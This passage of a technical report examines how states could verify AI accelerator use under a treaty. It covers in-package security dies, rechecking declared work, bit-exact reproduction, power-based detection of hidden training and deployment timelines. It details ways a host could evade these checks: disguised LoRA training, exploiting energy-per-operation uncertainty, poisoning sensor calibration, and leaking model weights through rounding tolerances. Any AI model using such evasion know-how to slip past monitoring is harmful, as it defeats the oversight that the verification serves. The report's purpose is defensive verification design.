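With 100 false blocks the chance is 41 per cent, and with 574 it is 95 per cent. A host would have to falsify far more blocks than that to disguise a large training run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about ten kernels, or small programs, a second. If each kernel counts as one block and the host falsifies 1 per cent of them on 10,000 accelerators, it produces about 1,000 false blocks a second and reaches 574 in less than a second.

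The security die could therefore check much less. If it checked one block in a million, the host would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught after about 3 million false blocks, or 50 minutes. The die wouldn't need the power of a whole computing unit for this. It could even just keep the hashes and choose the blocks, and leave the recalculation to a secure facility elsewhere, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for their gateway. This would suit a small die made on an old process, but the host would have to store the data until the facility had finished with it.

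#### Undeclared work

Rechecking can expose only false statements about the work a host declares. Suppose a host declares an inference job that uses 60 per cent of an accelerator's capacity and secretly trains a model with the other 40 per cent. Every block of the declared job is correct, so rechecking has no chance of detecting the training, however often the security die does it.

Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying that declared uses are accurate from verifying that there are no undeclared uses. The second goal requires an account of the accelerator's whole capacity, including any time reported as idle. Inspectors could compare the declared work with the most the accelerator could have done, and use power as a cross-check. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested the power check with training hidden in declared serving. Baker and colleagues still list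 as an open problem how to use the data that accelerators exchange to confirm that a cluster ran only the claimed workload.

A host can also mislead inspectors with a record in which every calculation is correct. It could stop a training run just below the limit, export the model and bring it back later as ordinary input data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect large inputs, or that the security die accept them only after a long delay. If each run could use 10<sup>26</sup> operations and every restart took three months, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take about 30 months.

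### When two honest runs disagree

Two correct runs of the same calculation can give different answers, which makes rechecking harder. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

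Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, and how they group them varies by chip model. In one example from *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the same calculation produces 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports that software settings can't remove such differences, because they come from the multiplication circuits.

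One response is to accept small errors, as *TAO* (2025) does by setting a tolerance for each type of operation. But any tolerance lets a dishonest host hide information in its answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that earlier checking methods leave room to hide about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days.

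Another response is to repeat the work on identical hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) requires everyone who runs or checks a job to use the same GPU model. This works among customers of one manufacturer, but a verifying state would have to obtain the host's accelerators and trust them to check others of the same design.

#### Reproducing every bit

More recent work removes the need for the host's hardware. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes software that imitates the multiplication circuits of four Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the V100 to the B200. The method requires access to each chip but not to its design. It feeds the chip inputs chosen to reveal how it rounds, builds a model, and compares the model with the chip on 10 million random inputs, repeating the process until every bit matches.

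Cankaya extended this approach to the main parts of a language model, using a program that runs on ordinary processors. For one type of layer, the program matched every intermediate value on four Nvidia GPUs. For the more complicated attention layer, it matched all 71 million values he compared, on an input of 4,000 tokens.

To repeat a job exactly, the verifier must know the accelerator model, the exact weights, how the host divided the work among accelerators, the software versions, and the batch size (the number of requests the accelerator processed together). Storing a hash of one value late in the calculation is enough to check everything that led to it.

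Checking requires a modest amount of computation. A check of 3,200 randomly chosen requests has a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1 per cent of all requests. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya's figures imply that this would take about 30 server processors a day, including a tenfold allowance for imitating the rounding.

Exact matching can also reveal some hidden work. If the host adds an undeclared request to a batch, the different batch size usually changes the rounding of the declared answers. But Cankaya found that batch size made no difference when the accelerator was reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens. He cites a usage study in which the average prompt was about 5,400 tokens, so this gap could matter in practice. The treaty could require software whose rounding always depends on the batch size, but a separate hidden job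 would still not change the declared answers.

The largest gap is training, which Cankaya did not test. Some training software lets parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so the same accelerator can give different answers on repeated runs. He reports that leading developers already prefer repeatable alternatives because they make training more stable. A treaty that limits training should require these alternatives, but someone still has to show that an outside verifier can reproduce a large training run bit for bit.

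### What inspectors still need to know about the compute die

Even with all these checks, a security die that only reports leaves four facts about the compute die for inspectors to establish:

- **Its connections.** Inspectors need to know every fast route by which data can leave, and to confirm that each one leads to the security die.
- **Its top speed.** This has to cover every level of precision and include any units that the manufacturer claims to have disabled.
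- **Its unobserved memory.** The amount of memory outside the security die's view limits the size of a job that one accelerator can do in secret.
- **Its rounding behaviour.** Without this, a verifier on different hardware can't repeat declared work exactly.

Rounding is the easiest to establish, because a compute die that rounded differently under test would later fail its rechecks. The other three need a physical examination, but a much coarser one than a search for Trojans. The 21-month scan of a B200 would take about an hour and a half if the pixels were 1 micrometre wide instead of about 10 nanometres and each took the same time. Inspectors should be able to use such images to count the computing units, measure the blocks of memory and find the pads for external links, though they might miss deliberately disguised circuits. They would have to examine a random sample of compute dies,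 and the host would have to reveal the dies' general layout.

If the security die has a gate, inspectors must also establish a fifth fact, whether the compute die actually stops when the gate closes. If they can't establish enough to rule out forbidden work, the draft treaty requires the host to switch the accelerators off and inspectors to keep confirming that they stay off.

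## Estimating AI compute from power and activity

A security die that measures power might detect an undeclared job running alongside declared work, which rechecking the declared work cannot do. The undeclared job uses energy regardless of what the compute die reports. Inspectors could try to determine three things, in increasing order of difficulty: whether an accelerator was idle, whether it was training a model or running one, and how many operations it performed.

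### What a neighbouring die can sense

| Signal | What it shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Supply current | Power, once multiplied by the voltage | The current does not normally pass through the security die |
| Supply voltage | Sudden changes in the compute die's activity | The regulators correct slower changes |
| Temperature | Average power over seconds or longer | It also depends on the cooling |
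| Link traffic | How much data moves, and when | It misses work that stays inside the package |

Current is the most useful of these signals. In a B200, roughly 1,500 amperes flow from the regulators to the compute die, so the security die would need a sensor on that path. A small coil inside the package, next to a supply conductor, would be harder to tamper with than the regulators' own readings. The coil would detect changes in the current but not a steady current.

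Voltage is easier to measure. The supply wiring has a slight resistance, so the voltage falls when the compute die draws more current. If that resistance were 20 millionths of an ohm, a current of 1,500 amperes would lower the voltage by 30 millivolts.

Two simple circuits can measure such dips. A ring oscillator slows down when its voltage falls, and a counter records how many cycles it completes in a fixed time. For example, a 100-megahertz oscillator completes 2,560 cycles in 25.6 microseconds. If its speed is proportional to the voltage, a 1 per cent dip lowers that count by about 26. The other circuit, a delay line, sends a pulse along a chain of logic gates and records how far it gets in one clock cycle. It can catch much shorter dips, but each reading is coarser. Heat also slows logic gates, so the security die would have to measure its own temperature and correct for it.

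The security die should have its own power supply, and only its sensor should connect to the compute die's supply. If the two dies shared a supply, the host could disturb the security die through the regulators, and the security die's activity would affect its readings. A die on a 130-nanometre process would probably need a higher voltage than the compute die anyway.

A sensor also measures only the supplies it is connected to, and a package usually has several. In the experiment in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the probe missed the current the GPU drew through its PCIe slot. Inspectors would have to check that the compute die had no unmeasured supply.

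Monfared and colleagues' work on a multi-die FPGA suggests that sensors on one die can detect tampering through a shared power network, but this is a different task from measuring how hard a neighbouring accelerator is working. Petrie and Aarne mention a power-measurement prototype for flexHEG, in which the guarantee processor is an extra component that measures the accelerator from outside. Experiments with external current probes give a clearer idea of what such a device could reveal.

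### Why equal power can mean unequal work

The power a chip uses is approximately:

*P* ≈ α × *C* × *V*<sup>2</sup> × *f* + *P*<sub>leak</sub>

- *P* is the power in watts.
- α is the fraction of the chip's capacitance that switches in a clock cycle, from 0 to 1.
- *C* is the total capacitance of the circuits, which determines how much charge they take at a given voltage.
- *V* is the supply voltage.
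- *f* is the clock frequency.
- *P*<sub>leak</sub> is the power that leaks through the transistors even when nothing switches.

The first term is the energy spent charging wires and transistors as bits change between 0 and 1. Nothing in the formula counts operations. If the chip completes *N* operations per clock cycle, it completes *N* × *f* a second, so the switching energy per operation is:

α × *C* × *V*<sup>2</sup> ÷ *N*

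The clock frequency cancels out, but the host controls most of the other factors. The data determines how many bits change, the number format determines how much circuitry each operation uses, and the host can adjust the voltage.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these effects on an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator. They multiplied matrices of the same size in five number formats, with six kinds of data, and read the energy from the chip's built-in meter. The energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 when only the format changed and by a factor of 1.9 when only the data changed. Fetching the data from HBM instead of on-chip memory added 4 per cent, though it would matter more for programs that do little arithmetic on each number. They could not vary the voltage, but estimate that it contributes another factor of about 1.5.

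The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules for an 8-bit operation on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for a 32-bit operation on data chosen to switch as many bits as possible. Multiplying zeros still counts as an operation, although it produces nothing useful.

Even the same job can take different amounts of energy. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB200 can perform 32-bit matrix multiplication by combining several 16-bit calculations. On large matrices, this method was about 40 per cent more power-efficient than using the chip's 32-bit circuits. A user can turn it on with a single software setting.

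### Whether an accelerator is idle

Idle and busy accelerators are easy to tell apart. Kimpson and colleagues' A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle, depending mainly on what it had just been running. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) found that Nvidia's newer B300 drew about 400 watts even on a program that used it very poorly.

A small amount of hidden work is harder to exclude. After allowing for meter error, Kimpson and colleagues put the A100's idle power within a range 41 watts wide. Running part of a real language model took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation in their measurements. At that rate, 41 watts could power about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, or 5 per cent of the A100's peak 16-bit speed. If inspectors knew exactly which idle state the chip was in, leaving only a meter error of about 8.5 watts, this would fall to about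 1 per cent. That should be good enough for accelerators that a treaty requires to stay unused, although switching them off would be simpler.

### Whether it is training or running a model

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that researchers could already identify some computing jobs from power use alone, but those studies did not involve anyone trying to hide a job. Scher and Thiergart thought classifying work by power use would be difficult if a state tried to evade detection, and easier if inspectors had temporary access to its code.

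Newer studies test deliberately disguised workloads. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine different readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, from the built-in meters of nine GPU models. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy over 1,404 runs. Against the hardest disguises that the software had not seen before, accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent. The method also relies on the chip's own meters, which could give false readings, as its other counters could.

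In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the auxiliary power cable of an Nvidia H200 instead of using the built-in meters. They recorded 930 five-second samples at 10 million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

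Training stands out because the accelerator periodically pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the model's weights. The update is limited by memory speed, so power briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of hiding this:

- dividing the update into smaller pieces
- slowing the training down
- mixing training steps with decoy inference
- training only a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA, and mixing that with inference

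For each disguise, a detector was trained on the other three. It caught each of the first three disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but caught the diluted LoRA training only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked specifically for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, which would slow a host substantially even if it escaped detection.

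These results are encouraging for an in-package sensor because most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz. Accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. The slow ring oscillator described above could take readings at that rate. But voltage regulators tend to correct changes this slow, so a voltage sensor might miss some of what a current probe detects. The states should test both sensors on a working accelerator before choosing.

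#### Looking for anything undeclared

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* instead describes software that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. The recordings cover 23.4 hours of one H200's supply current, at about 200,000 readings a second. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second periods containing hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training inserted between periods of declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

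This fits treaty verification well, because the host has to declare its work anyway. But the test used only one small model (168 million parameters) and did not include diluted LoRA. An alarm also does not identify the undeclared work. The software flagged scientific computing almost as strongly as training, and flagged a training run that discarded every update. Inspectors would need to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

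Large training runs may be easier to recognise across many accelerators, because the accelerators work in step and their power peaks coincide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training came within about 3 per cent of the maximum rated power and inference within about 21 per cent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of training steps in the combined power draw of simulated data centres. Security dies with accurate clocks could look for the same rhythm by comparing when their power readings rise and fall.

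Ansari warns, however, that training and inference could become harder to separate as their computations grow more alike. This would affect a treaty that allowed only declared jobs less than one that tried to permit all inference and restrict all training.

### How many operations fit in a day's energy

An accelerator that draws 1,000 watts for a day uses 86.4 megajoules (1,000 × 86,400 joules). Assuming 0.5 to 2 trillion operations per joule, it would perform between 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> and 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

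Measurements from real chips can replace the assumed efficiency. Zand and colleagues report how many images per joule the B200 and B300 processed with several image-recognition models. Multiplying these figures by the approximate number of operations each model needs per image gives operations per joule. ResNet-50 needs about 8.2 billion operations per image, ConvNeXt-Base about 31 billion, and ViT-Large about 123 billion, assuming it divides images into squares 16 pixels wide. The A100 figures come from Kimpson and colleagues' measurements of energy per operation.

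| Chip and work | Trillion operations per joule | Operations in 86.4 megajoules |
|---|---|---|
| B200, ViT-Large, 16-bit | 0.63 | 5.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| B200, ConvNeXt-Base, 16-bit | 0.27 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| B200, ResNet-50, 16-bit | 0.14 | 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| B300, ConvNeXt-Base, 16-bit | 0.09 | 7.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| A100, matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 0.46 to 0.91 | 3.9 to 7.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
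| A100, multiplying zeros, 8-bit | 1.27 | 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| A100, costliest data, 32-bit | 0.05 | 4.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

On the A100, the choice of format and data changes the estimate by a factor of about 25. The three B200 results differ by more than a factor of four, even though all use 16-bit numbers. Much of that difference comes from utilisation, because a chip still uses power while it waits. For example, the B300 drew 38 per cent as much power on ConvNeXt-Base as on ViT-Large, but performed only about 5 per cent as many operations a second. Zand and colleagues suspect that immature software, or the delay in starting many small programs, left the chip idle between calculations.

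A treaty that limits total operations should therefore count them by assuming that chips ran at top speed for the whole elapsed time, and use power measurements to cross-check the declared work. This is safer than relying on a simple conversion from energy to operations.

### Hiding work in an honest-looking total

A host can exploit the uncertainty in energy per operation. It declares a job that could plausibly take a lot of energy, runs it as cheaply as possible, and spends the difference on something else. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most it could hide:

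hidden operations ≤ [(*e*<sub>high</sub> − *e*<sub>low</sub>) × *D* + *E*<sub>idle</sub>] ÷ *e*<sub>hidden</sub>

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, and *e*<sub>high</sub> and *e*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy each could use. *E*<sub>idle</sub> is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses regardless of its work, and *e*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

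For example, suppose an A100 spends 42 per cent of one second on declared 16-bit work, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. Each could use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the energy used by the declared work is uncertain by about 143 joules. Uncertainty in idle power adds 41 joules, for a total of 184. A hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so that much energy could power about 3.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> of them. This is 116 per cent of the number of 16-bit operations the A100 could do in a full second. The hidden operations would fit into the remaining 58 per cent of the second because the A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

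That is an upper limit, and a real chip may not reach all the favourable extremes at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested the evasion in practice. One run performed the declared work on data that takes more energy to process and then sat idle. The other performed the same number of operations on data that takes less energy and filled some of the spare time with hidden 8-bit work. The total energy of the two runs matched closely enough to avoid an alarm, even though the second hid operations equal to 41 per cent of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Their test compared only total energy, so checking how power varied over time might have caught the hidden work.

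Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by repeating the declared job on their own accelerators and measuring its energy. This lowers the upper limit from 116 to 34 per cent if the two sets of accelerators differ only slightly in efficiency and the inspectors know the voltage and clock speed at which the host ran the job. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2 to 3 per cent among A100s of the same model, but they say no available method can reliably determine the host's voltage and clock speed. Without that information, the limit stays near 100 per cent.

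A security die inside the package might help. The energy of each operation depends on voltage and not directly on clock speed, so a trusted voltage sensor would remove much of the uncertainty. The sensor would have to measure the voltage that reaches the arithmetic circuits, which may differ from the package's supply if the compute die has its own regulators. Baker and colleagues also list a related unsolved problem, predicting how much power a declared job should draw when it runs efficiently.

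If inspectors also assume that the hidden work resembles the language-model calculations Kimpson and colleagues measured, and that the chip is warmed up, the limit falls to 5.9 per cent. That is a large improvement, but 5.9 per cent of 100,000 accelerators would still equal the full capacity of 5,900. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their limit to whole data centres, where the host could also choose how to divide the declared work among chips.

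### Calibrating the sensor

A sensor that works on one accelerator may need adjustment on another, because the wiring, cooling and chips differ slightly. Inspectors should therefore calibrate each sensor after assembly, in the server where it will operate.

Readings also drift over time. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, software trained on about four minutes of declared inference wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the rest of that recording and 29 per cent of inference on other days. Software trained on recordings from several days wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of inference on the test day. Inspectors should therefore spread calibration over several days and repeat it after major maintenance or software changes.

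Inspectors also have to make sure that the host does not cheat during calibration. The software in the experiment learned what declared work looked like from one set of recordings and used a second set to choose the alarm threshold. Adding 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 periods in the second set made the software miss the best-disguised hidden training completely. The software also raised no extra alarms, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

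Leaving out some declared work can cause the same problem. When the first set contained only text generation but the second also contained idle periods, the alarm level rose so far that the software missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. When both sets lacked idle periods, the software raised an alarm during almost all idle time, but inspectors would at least notice this error.

One remedy is for inspectors to run known training from time to time and check that the alarm goes off. This would have exposed the software that missed all 188 episodes, but not the software corrupted by 18 periods of training, which still detected ordinary training, so inspectors should also run disguised training.

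### What the readings could give away

Power readings can reveal more than the type of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Other attacks reconstructed users' text from mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and the choice of parts gives clues about the text. A host could reasonably worry that a sensor a few millimetres from its processor would make such attacks easier.

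Taking fewer readings reduces the risk of leaking secrets. Rahman and Tajdari needed only one set of readings a second for ordinary cases, although they also used temperature, memory and other data. A rate of 39,000 readings a second suited Gargiulo and Kulp's method, but that is still about 20 readings per token on an accelerator generating 2,000 tokens a second. That may be enough to leak something about the text, so the states should try to extract secrets from readings taken at the chosen rate before they approve it.

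They should also build the limit into the circuit. It could allow a ring oscillator's counter to be read only once every 25.6 microseconds, or once a second if that proved enough. Auditors could confirm this from the agreed design and the images of the die. A limit in firmware would be weaker, because an update could remove it.

The security die could then analyse the readings itself and send out only a signed result, such as "no undeclared work detected", at fixed intervals. It would delete the raw readings after a short time. If an alarm went off, the host could let inspectors examine the relevant readings in a secure facility instead of sending them to the verifying state.

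## Time needed to reach the installed fleet

Nobody can add a security die to a finished accelerator package, so an agreement that relies on the die has to wait until new accelerators outnumber or replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerator makers would need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs. The new accelerators would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started the design changes in January 2027, the new accelerators would displace the older ones between September 2030 and November 2034.

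### A schedule from January 2027

The illustrative schedule below is for a security die soldered beside the compute die. It assumes that 15 engineers work on the security die for 18 months, or about 23 person-years, which is within Petrie and Aarne's range of 10 to 40.

| Step | Months after the decision | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the specification | 0–9 | Early design of the security die |
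| Design the security die | 6–24 | Changes to the compute die |
| Change the compute die and interposer | 9–30 | Design and first audit of the security die |
| Make and audit the first security dies | 24–30 | Final work on the compute die |
| Build and test trial packages | 30–36 | Audits of further security dies |
| Qualify the product | 36–42 | Production of security dies for stock |
| Begin volume production | 42 | Audits of each new batch |

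One after another, these steps would take 66 months. Overlapping them brings the start of volume production forward to July 2030.

The overlap depends on settling the connection between the dies early, including pad positions, voltages and message formats. The two design teams can then work separately, and the assembler can test heat and solder joints with dummy dies. If auditors find a flaw in the security die, its designers can correct it without changing the compute die, as long as the pads stay in place.

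Qualification, which tests whether finished packages survive heat and ageing, requires the final versions of both dies. A mistake in the compute die's connections is the more serious risk because the manufacturer would need new masks to fix it and might miss a product generation. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) puts the gap between generations at 12 to 18 months.

Petrie and Aarne's lower figure of one year seems too optimistic for a security die. They note that Nvidia does not publish its design timelines, but some sources give three years for a major change. If the design work takes 3 to 4 years, displacement would end between September 2032 and November 2034.

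### How quickly new accelerators take over

The figures of 2.7 and 3.9 years match medians from an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, which measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute. The first figure covers all chips, and the second covers the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards. The second is more relevant today, although five designs are a small sample.

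A treaty also needs to know what share of all installed computing power has the die. If nobody retires any old accelerators, that share is:

*s* × (1 − *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>)

Here *s* is the share of new computing power that comes from accelerators with the die, *g* is the factor by which installed computing power grows each year, and *t* is the number of years since volume production began. The table assumes that every new accelerator has the die.

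| Annual growth | Years to 50% coverage | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

Recent growth is close to the middle row. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, coverage would reach 92 per cent after 2.7 years and 97 per cent after 3.9 years, so Petrie and Aarne's displacement estimate still looks reasonable.

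Growth may not continue at this pace for long enough, though. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the pace can last beyond 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the electricity supply. The first security dies would enter volume production around 2030.

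In one fast transition, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, rose from 3 per cent of the installed computing power of Nvidia's AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 to 77 per cent in the last quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The share of the previous generation, Ampere, fell from 86 to 21 per cent, but its computing power hardly changed, going from 8.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 8.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those older chips could still perform about 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year, enough for 100 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

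High coverage is therefore not enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity will stay outside any hardware regime during the transition. The states would have to monitor those older accelerators in other ways, switch them off or destroy them.

Waiting for installed accelerators to wear out would take too long. Critics quoted by SpaceDaily say AI chips realistically last two or three years, while Nvidia defends the industry's estimate of four to six. The same article cites an annual failure rate of 9 per cent from a Meta study. At that rate, 62 per cent of the chips would still work after five years.

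Many owners will retire their chips earlier for commercial reasons. Princeton CITP explains that when electricity is limited, a data centre can earn more by giving the power to newer chips. But an accelerator that is too expensive to run commercially could still be useful in a secret cluster, so inspectors should watch the destruction of both the accelerator and its memory. SemiAnalysis reported in August 2025 that buyers in China were recovering restricted HBM by desoldering it from finished packages.

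Other published estimates vary widely. Scher and Thiergart allow 2 to 5 years for new chips with stronger security, including the time to saturate the installed stock. Two years looks too short, because at current growth it takes 2.5 years to reach 90 per cent coverage once the design is ready. Ansari cites a slower estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for deployment.

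### The 2027 goal

Petrie and Aarne chose 2027 because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030, and developers might keep using that hardware well into the next decade. A security die inside the package will not be ready by then, because even if manufacturers started in January 2027 and needed only a year, the first products would arrive in 2028.

Their faster route was to update the firmware of existing accelerators or add parts to them. They thought this was possible in 2 to 4 years if integration was straightforward. A project that began when they published in April 2025 would finish between 2027 and 2029.

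The technology still needs basic development. The think tank IFP has proposed a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype of a guarantee processor and its enclosure. If the programme began in January 2027, industry would receive the prototype at the end of 2029 and would still have to turn it into a product. The schedule above is faster because it assumes a simpler die and manufacturers that cooperate from the start.

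Missing 2027 has a greater effect on the amount of computing power left uncovered than on the percentage covered. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's installed AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If that total grew 2.5-fold each year, three more years without the die would leave the equivalent of about 230 million H100s uncovered.

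### Openings in product roadmaps

Several products already use separate dies for functions that used to share one, which could make room for a security die. The table shows how far each product has progressed. Announcements are weak evidence of progress because a new part still has to go through sampling, when customers test early versions, before it ships in quantity.

| Product or plan | Status | Possible opening |
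|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's B200 | Shipping | The assembler already joins two compute dies with silicon bridges |
| NVLink Fusion | Open to partners; Amazon has committed to it for Trainium4 | Other companies can build Nvidia's link into their chips |
| NVHBM | Announced in August 2026 | A standard logic die beneath the memory |
| Marvell's custom HBM | Offered to buyers of custom chips | The buyer can change the interface to the memory |
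| Custom HBM4 base dies | Under development for several accelerators in August 2025 | The buyer can choose some of the logic under the memory |
| Hybrid bonding in HBM | Postponed from HBM4 to HBM4E as of August 2025 | Denser connections within the stack |
| Huawei's own HBM | Research scale in August 2025 | A Chinese source of memory and packaging |

Nvidia plans to make NVHBM available from several memory makers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils NVHBM Memory To Turbocharge AI Chip Speeds By 30%*. A common design could put a security function in many accelerators at once. But Amazon's chip division, the partner HotHardware names, has not committed to using NVHBM in any particular product.

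AMD also moved memory controllers off the main processor in its Radeon RX 7900 XTX graphics card. SemiAnalysis lists AMD, OpenAI and Nvidia among the companies planning custom HBM. Marvell's *Custom HBM Compute Architecture* describes work with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix on memory interfaces for individual customers.

These products are mainly useful to an accelerator's own designer. An interlock that handles NVLink traffic would probably need a licence from Nvidia, and the states could not publish the licensed circuits without Nvidia's permission. A UCIe port would avoid part of this problem, so the states should ask each manufacturer to include one that an outside die can use.

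Hybrid bonding is unlikely to be the fastest option. SemiAnalysis says it took a long time to reach volume production at TSMC, even where the benefits were clear. Memory makers also need it less now that the industry has raised the permitted height of an HBM stack to 775 µm, which leaves room for more layers joined with solder. This is another reason to mount a first security die beside the compute die.

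An agreement cannot rely on Nvidia alone. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, which together had the computing power of 2 million H100s. If the manufacturers that adopt the die supply only 80 per cent of new computing power, coverage cannot exceed 80 per cent while older accelerators and other makers' products remain in use.

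### Packaging capacity and cost

A small security die made on an old process does not compete for the most advanced chip factories, but it needs space and time on the packaging line. CoWoS, TSMC's method for mounting compute dies and HBM side by side, was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025.

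A security die 2 millimetres square with a 1-millimetre gap on each side takes up 16 square millimetres, or about 0.6 per cent of an assumed 2,800-square-millimetre interposer. Failed packages would probably reduce output more than the lost space. If attaching the die ruined 1 per cent of packages, the manufacturer would need about 1 per cent more packaging capacity to deliver the same number of accelerators.

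When packaging fails, the manufacturer cannot recover the compute dies or the HBM. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the cost of a B200's compute dies at about $900, its HBM at about $2,900, and its packaging at about $1,100. Packaging failures already add about $1,000 to the cost of each good B200.

The table gives an illustrative cost for a fleet of 4 million accelerators priced at $30,000 each.

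| Item | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|
| Development, at IFP's $30 million | $7.50 |
| Silicon for the security die | Under $1 |
| Packages ruined, at 1% | $49 in parts, or $300 in lost sales |
| Teardowns, at 29 per 10,000 accelerators | $87 |

The total is about $145 if the manufacturer can easily replace ruined packages. If packaging capacity is the bottleneck, each ruined package is a lost sale, and the total rises to about $395. These totals are 0.5 and 1.3 per cent of the selling price. Petrie and Aarne consider an increase of 1 to 2 per cent acceptable, so neither total exceeds their range. Both totals exclude the cost of redesigning the compute die, qualifying the package and delivering more slowly during inspection.

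The assembler could reduce the loss by attaching and testing the security die before adding the HBM. Epoch AI reports that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

### Why a manufacturer would take part

IFP argues that companies are unlikely to develop this hardware on their own, because none has the necessary combination of skills, resources and incentives. Most of the benefit goes to the public, while the manufacturer bears the risk of delay. The manufacturer would also have to disclose part of its package design and persuade customers that a foreign-approved die would not be used to spy on them or shut down their accelerators.

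Chipmakers have some commercial reasons to cooperate. IFP suggests that verification hardware could let companies export chips more broadly while still limiting how buyers use them. AI developers also want to protect their model weights, and Petrie and Aarne expect this demand to produce better tamper resistance. But a customer that wants protection from thieves will probably trust Nvidia's own security hardware, so this demand alone may not lead to a die that a rival state can audit.

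Regulation therefore seems necessary, at least to make all the manufacturers act together. Because there are so few of these companies, a few governments could reach most of the market through them. Ansari warns that this leverage may weaken as chip manufacturing spreads, and that 6 to 8 years of development and deployment leaves almost no margin for delay.

### One die for everyone or several

A common die would need only one design review and one audit programme. Under the sampling plan for the 0.1 per cent case, the two states together would destroy about 6,000 dies. If five manufacturers each used a different die, the states would have to destroy about 30,000 to apply the same standard to each.

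A common die has to work with the fastest link on any accelerator, and the slowest negotiation could delay the whole programme. A single flaw in the die could also affect every fleet. Separate dies can match each manufacturer's links and release dates more closely, but the states would have to repeat much of the audit for each one.

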